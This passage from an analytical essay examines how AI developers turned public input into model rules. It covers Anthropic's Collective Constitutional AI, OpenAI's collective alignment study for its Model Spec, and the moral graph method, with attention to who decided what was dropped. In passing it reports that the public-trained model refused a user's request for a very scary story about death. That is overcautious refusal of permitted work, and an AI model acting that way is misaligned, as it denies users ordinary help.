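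She may also have good reasons to rule out some repairs. The appeal to equality that justified screening out the preference for executives also justifies keeping the principle for traits such as status. But it doesn't settle whether age is relevantly different. The forum's votes can't settle that either, because the "age is different" and "ignore age" groups are the same size.

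## Who decides what is dropped when AI developers use public input

AI developers have faced choices similar to the imaginary regulator's, but with real people's answers. Anthropic and OpenAI have each asked about 1,000 people how a chatbot should behave and drawn written rules from the answers. A research group funded by OpenAI has instead tried to collect the values behind people's answers. None of them could use everything people said, so somebody had to decide what to drop, merge or reword.

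### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) let members of the public write a constitution, the list of principles that a model learns from in constitutional AI. CIP argues that public input is crucial because generative AI will shape how people work and communicate. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and geography. The team admitted only people who had both read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter had attracted spam. The filter also excluded many people whom chatbots would affect, since only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT in March 2023.

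Participants used Polis, a website that groups people by how they vote. They could agree or disagree with statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things", or pass, and they could add statements of their own. The researchers posted 21 statements to get them started and based seven of these on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then cut the list down in four stages:

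| Stage | Who decided | Stated ground | What was left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation | The researchers | Duplicate, nonsensical, offensive, irrelevant or unintelligible | 275 statements |
| Selection | A formula, with a cut-off the researchers chose | Agreement across opinion groups | 95 ideas |
| Merging | Three people, who settled differences by consensus | Repeated ideas should not get extra weight | A shorter list of statements |
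| Rewording | The researchers | Training needs instructions in a set form | 75 principles |

The researchers removed three-quarters of the statements during moderation, on grounds they had set beforehand based on existing guidelines for Polis. Where they could, they rewrote statements instead of deleting them. They give examples of what they removed but don't report how many statements were removed on each ground. Removing a duplicate loses none of the public's input, but removing a statement as offensive or irrelevant requires a judgment. For example, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because changing a chatbot's constitution would not enable it to report anything. That was reasonable in 2023, but an AI agent with access to email could report a crime, so the same statement would now deserve a vote.

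To select among the remaining statements, the researchers used a score called group-aware consensus. Polis had sorted the participants into two groups with different voting patterns, and the score multiplies the groups' levels of agreement:

Score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

Suppose 95% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one agree with a statement. The larger group was nearly twice the size of the other, so about 79% of all participants agree. But the statement scores only 0.475 (0.95 × 0.50) and fails, because the effective cut-off was 0.723. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) praises constitutional AI for being easier to understand and debate than crowdworkers' ratings, but objects that the collective version involves a kind of majority rule. The formula partly answers this objection, because no statement could pass without the support of at least 72.3% of each group.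 It does not protect a minority too small or scattered for the software to identify as a group. The score also depends on the number of groups. A statement with 90% support in every group scores 0.81 if there are two groups but 0.66 if there are four.

The researchers set the cut-off by counting 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution and keeping the public's highest-scoring statements until they also had 95. They wanted a list of similar length so that their training method would work and the comparison would be fair, but they admit that there was no "true" reference point. More than half of the 275 statements fell below the cut-off, although the researchers had told participants that the rules they voted on would "directly instruct our AI chatbot's behavior".

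One statement that fell below the cutoff put the common good above individual rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. The researchers had written both to start the voting. Dropping both avoids a contradiction by leaving the group with no position, as List and Pettit's very high threshold does. A model still has to answer questions that involve this conflict, and the public constitution contains no guidance on how to do so.

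### What merging and rewording changed

Participants wrote that "AI should only be used as a tool for good". The researchers merged this with two similar statements into an instruction to choose the response "most oriented towards the good". The instruction only describes a good answer and drops the original limit on what people may do with an AI. There may have been no better way to use the statement, because a training principle can't bind a company's customers.

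The training format also turned prohibitions into comparisons. "The AI should never control, rule or lead humans" became a preference for the response "least likely" to do so. If both available responses are domineering, training favors the milder one.

Most of the merging was harmless, and the researchers kept the public's odder ideas. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) prints all 75 principles, including a preference for the response with "the least jealousy towards humans". Anthropic's own 58 principles follow, so readers can compare the two lists. About half of the concepts overlap, but the public's list puts more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities.

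Merging gave each public idea a single entry, whereas Anthropic's constitution uses the word "harmless" six times. Huang and colleagues thought that repeating ideas would weight them arbitrarily. But if many people submit the same idea, they may care about it, and the votes measured only agreement with a statement, not how much it mattered to people. The final list also includes a principle that favours going along with a user's questions "without filter", which conflicts with another that forbids advice on unlawful acts. The researchers left such trade-offs to the model.

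### How the trained model compared

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The models scored almost the same on tests of general knowledge (72.3% and 72.4%) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%), and human raters found them about equally helpful. The public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test. On harmlessness, it scored 0 and the other model scored 22, a barely statistically significant difference. The paper's table labels the same scores "harmfulness", which would reverse the result.

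The public model's answers to political survey questions were slightly less like those of Americans, across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model declined to give an opinion more often. This result is compatible with following the public's input, since people who want an impartial chatbot aren't asking for one that shares their views.

These tests don't establish that the model followed the public's rules. *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had not yet studied how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle. A rule can also apply more broadly than voters probably intended. For example, one principle favours the response that is "least scary", and the public model refused when a user asked for a very scary story about death. Participants had voted on the general statement without seeing how a model would apply it.

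Anthropic later added at least one principle from this work, on disability rights, to Claude 3's constitution, according to the model's 2024 model card.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's description of how its models should behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (OpenAI, February 2025) reported that pilot studies with about 1,000 people had informed some changes to it. *Collective alignment* (OpenAI, August 2025) describes a further study with about 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English.

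OpenAI asked people for verdicts on cases, whereas Anthropic had asked for principles. Participants, who did not have to read the Spec, each saw between 5 and 20 prompts, ranked four responses to each one, and explained the ranking. OpenAI then worked out which rules would fit their answers. This resembles Baderin's proposal that the public should judge cases and philosophers should supply the principles, except that here a company supplies them.

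To find disagreements, OpenAI had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same responses according to the Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and the disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure may overstate how well the Spec matches people's views. OpenAI had previously trained the model on data about human preferences, so its rankings may have matched people's even where the Spec was vague.

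OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. In one, a model looked for patterns, suggested changes and kept those that brought the ranking model closer to the participants. In the other, a researcher read the answers and proposed changes, and a model then checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher sometimes noticed more than the automated method did, inferring in one conversation that participants would want a response to indirect signs of suicidal intent. But different rules can fit the same rankings, as they did with the British juries' votes, and OpenAI concedes that inferring a general rule from rankings "is not an exact science". It did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant.

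OpenAI staff then weighed the proposals against safety policy, product changes already under way, practical limits and risks that the survey could not reveal. OpenAI distinguished clarifications of the existing text from changes of principle. It also said it was less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy, especially platform-level rules, which users cannot override.

| Result | Subject | Ground |
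|---|---|---|
| Adopted | New wording on political content | It fitted what participants wanted |
| Declined | Tailored political content | Risk of targeted persuasion on a large scale |
| Deferred | Erotica for consenting adults | Participants had not weighed children's safety or emotional reliance |

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary, gives the new wording on political content but describes tailored political content as deferred. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) lists tailored political content as not adopted. The difference matters to participants because a company that defers a proposal has promised to look at it again. OpenAI's later *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is still investing in collective alignment as a way to get public feedback.

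### Asking for the value behind the answer

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) think, in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, that Anthropic's process gathered comments, not values. They are right that some of the results are too vague to guide a model, such as the principle favouring the response with "the most good qualities". But their examples of shared "values" from the process include the statement that the AI should not give advice, which Huang and colleagues had dropped for lack of support.

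Their alternative is the moral graph, which records people's values and which of those values other participants consider wiser. They tested it on 500 Americans who resembled the population in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot. The questions came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son refuses to do his homework, and someone asking what weapons the January 6 rioters used.

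1. A chatbot built on GPT-4 interviews the participant about what the answer should take into account. If he replies with a slogan, it asks about choices he has made himself and what he paid attention to when making them.
2. The chatbot writes a "values card", which has a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. The participant can edit it until he is satisfied.
3. GPT-4 writes stories about people who move from one participant's value to another's. Participants read three of these and say whether the person in each story became wiser.
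4. If a majority agrees, the researchers draw an arrow from the first value to the second in the graph.
5. An algorithm called PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages, finds the leading values. An arrow counts for more if it comes from a value that is itself highly ranked.

The result had 85 values and 100 arrows. It gave experience more influence than a simple vote did. Among 60 conversations in which participants said they had had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy". As the researchers added more participants' judgments, this value rose to the top under PageRank but fell slightly in a count of direct votes. This is promising, but the value appeared in only 22% of those conversations, or about 13. Someone who thinks a fetus has a right to life might also dispute who counts as an expert on the question.

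The main exclusion happens during the interview. Klingefjord and colleagues classify a statement as ideological if it aims to justify one social order or political arrangement over another, and the chatbot looks for a personal value behind it. One participant began with "Abortion is murder" and still ended up with a card. He may sincerely value helping the girl find someone with more experience of life, but he also made a claim about what abortion is, which the card doesn't record. The definition would also apply to "slavery should be abolished", which is about a political arrangement and is one of the clearest moral judgments people make. Unlike the philosophical filters for prejudice, this filter can remove a judgment because of its form, however good the reasons for it.

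Klingefjord and colleagues also leave out conflicts that they cannot resolve by finding a value both sides consider wiser. They estimate that these are about 4% of cases, and they leave them to the model's discretion. The figure is low partly because the interviews have already turned opposing political positions into personal values, which conflict less often. Another concern is that GPT-4 helps write the cards and invents the stories. The researchers acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people.

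About 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their value had ended up in a fair place in the graph. The ratings were higher than those from two Polis exercises the researchers ran for comparison. But a person who has just spent 15 minutes with an attentive interviewer may feel well represented without knowing what the method left out. Lowe did most of his work on the study while at OpenAI, whose programme on democratic input supported it. The study stopped before training a model on the graph, so it does not show how such a model would behave.

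### Comparing the exclusion rules

| | Collective Constitutional AI | OpenAI's August 2025 study | Moral graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the exclusion rule public beforehand? | The researchers fixed the moderation grounds in advance, but the instructions mentioned no cut-off | OpenAI explained the grounds for its review when it reported the results | The researchers built their definition of a value into the interview and explained it in the paper |
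| Could participants contest exclusions? | They could send feedback, but the paper describes no appeal against moderation or merging | OpenAI did not take the final proposals back to them | They could edit their own cards and rate their place in the graph, but not restore an omitted conflict |
| Did anyone deliberate? | Participants voted separately | Participants ranked responses separately, and staff discussed the proposals | Participants talked to a chatbot and read stories, but did not talk to one another |

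Participants had the most control over their own words in the moral graph study, because nobody finalised a card without them. The other two organisations reworded what people had said, or inferred rules from it, without asking them to approve the result. Huang and colleagues published their data, as did OpenAI, so outsiders can check some of these decisions, but a participant would have to search the files to find out whether their statement had been dropped.

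Participants in these studies did not discuss the questions with each other, unlike people in the deliberative forums on AI that Meta and other companies have sponsored. Anthropic described its project as an "online deliberation process", but Huang and colleagues name the lack of deliberation between participants as something to improve. In OpenAI's study, only its own staff discussed the proposals together, which let them weigh one consideration against another. Members of the public contributed rankings and short explanations that they had written alone.

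### Who should have the last word

A developer has a good reason to keep a veto, because it is held responsible for the harm its models do. If a chatbot sends millions of voters messages designed to exploit their individual fears, nobody will hold the survey's 1,000 participants responsible, and those voters never agreed to let the participants accept the risk for them. The participants also considered each prompt in isolation. A single leaflet written for farmers looks harmless, but they were not asked what would happen if a campaign produced a different one for every voter in the country. OpenAI relied on that consideration when it declined to allow tailored political content.

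Critics can reply that if a developer keeps only the public input it already agreed with, its model behaves as it would have without the survey, but the company can claim public support. Anthropic raised a similar concern when it announced *Collective Constitutional AI* in 2023, saying that a small number of developers set the values of AI models and that the public has little opportunity to weigh in. A survey doesn't change that if the same developers decide which answers count. OpenAI is also reluctant to change the rules at the top of its hierarchy, so the public has least influence over the rules that users can't override.

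The number of proposals a company adopts doesn't settle this dispute. Suppose two companies each adopt 80 of 100 public proposals. If the first already favoured all 80 and the second favoured only 50 of its 80, the survey changed none of the first company's decisions and 30 of the second's. An outsider can't tell the two apart unless each company wrote down its own position on the likely questions before it saw the answers. A company could give a sealed copy to an independent body and publish it with the results.

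The reason for giving a developer a veto also limits how the developer may use it. Responsibility for harm is a reason to refuse a dangerous rule, but not a rule that would merely be expensive or disrupt a planned product. OpenAI's review considered both safety and product plans, so a participant would need to know which of these decided the outcome of each proposal.

Openly refusing a public request also damages public input less than silently revising it. If a company says that people asked for tailored political content and that it will not provide it, everyone can see what the public wanted and argue about the refusal. But researchers who turn a limit on how people may use AI into a preference for good answers still present the new principle as the public's, and a reader may not realise that they have overruled the public.

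A developer that refuses a proposal could also explain its reason to the participants and ask them again. OpenAI could describe the danger of mass persuasion, present the best counterarguments, and then repeat its question about tailored political content. Some people would probably change their minds, which would give the company better support for its decision. If most participants still wanted the change, OpenAI could refuse anyway, but it could no longer justify the refusal by saying that they had overlooked the risk.
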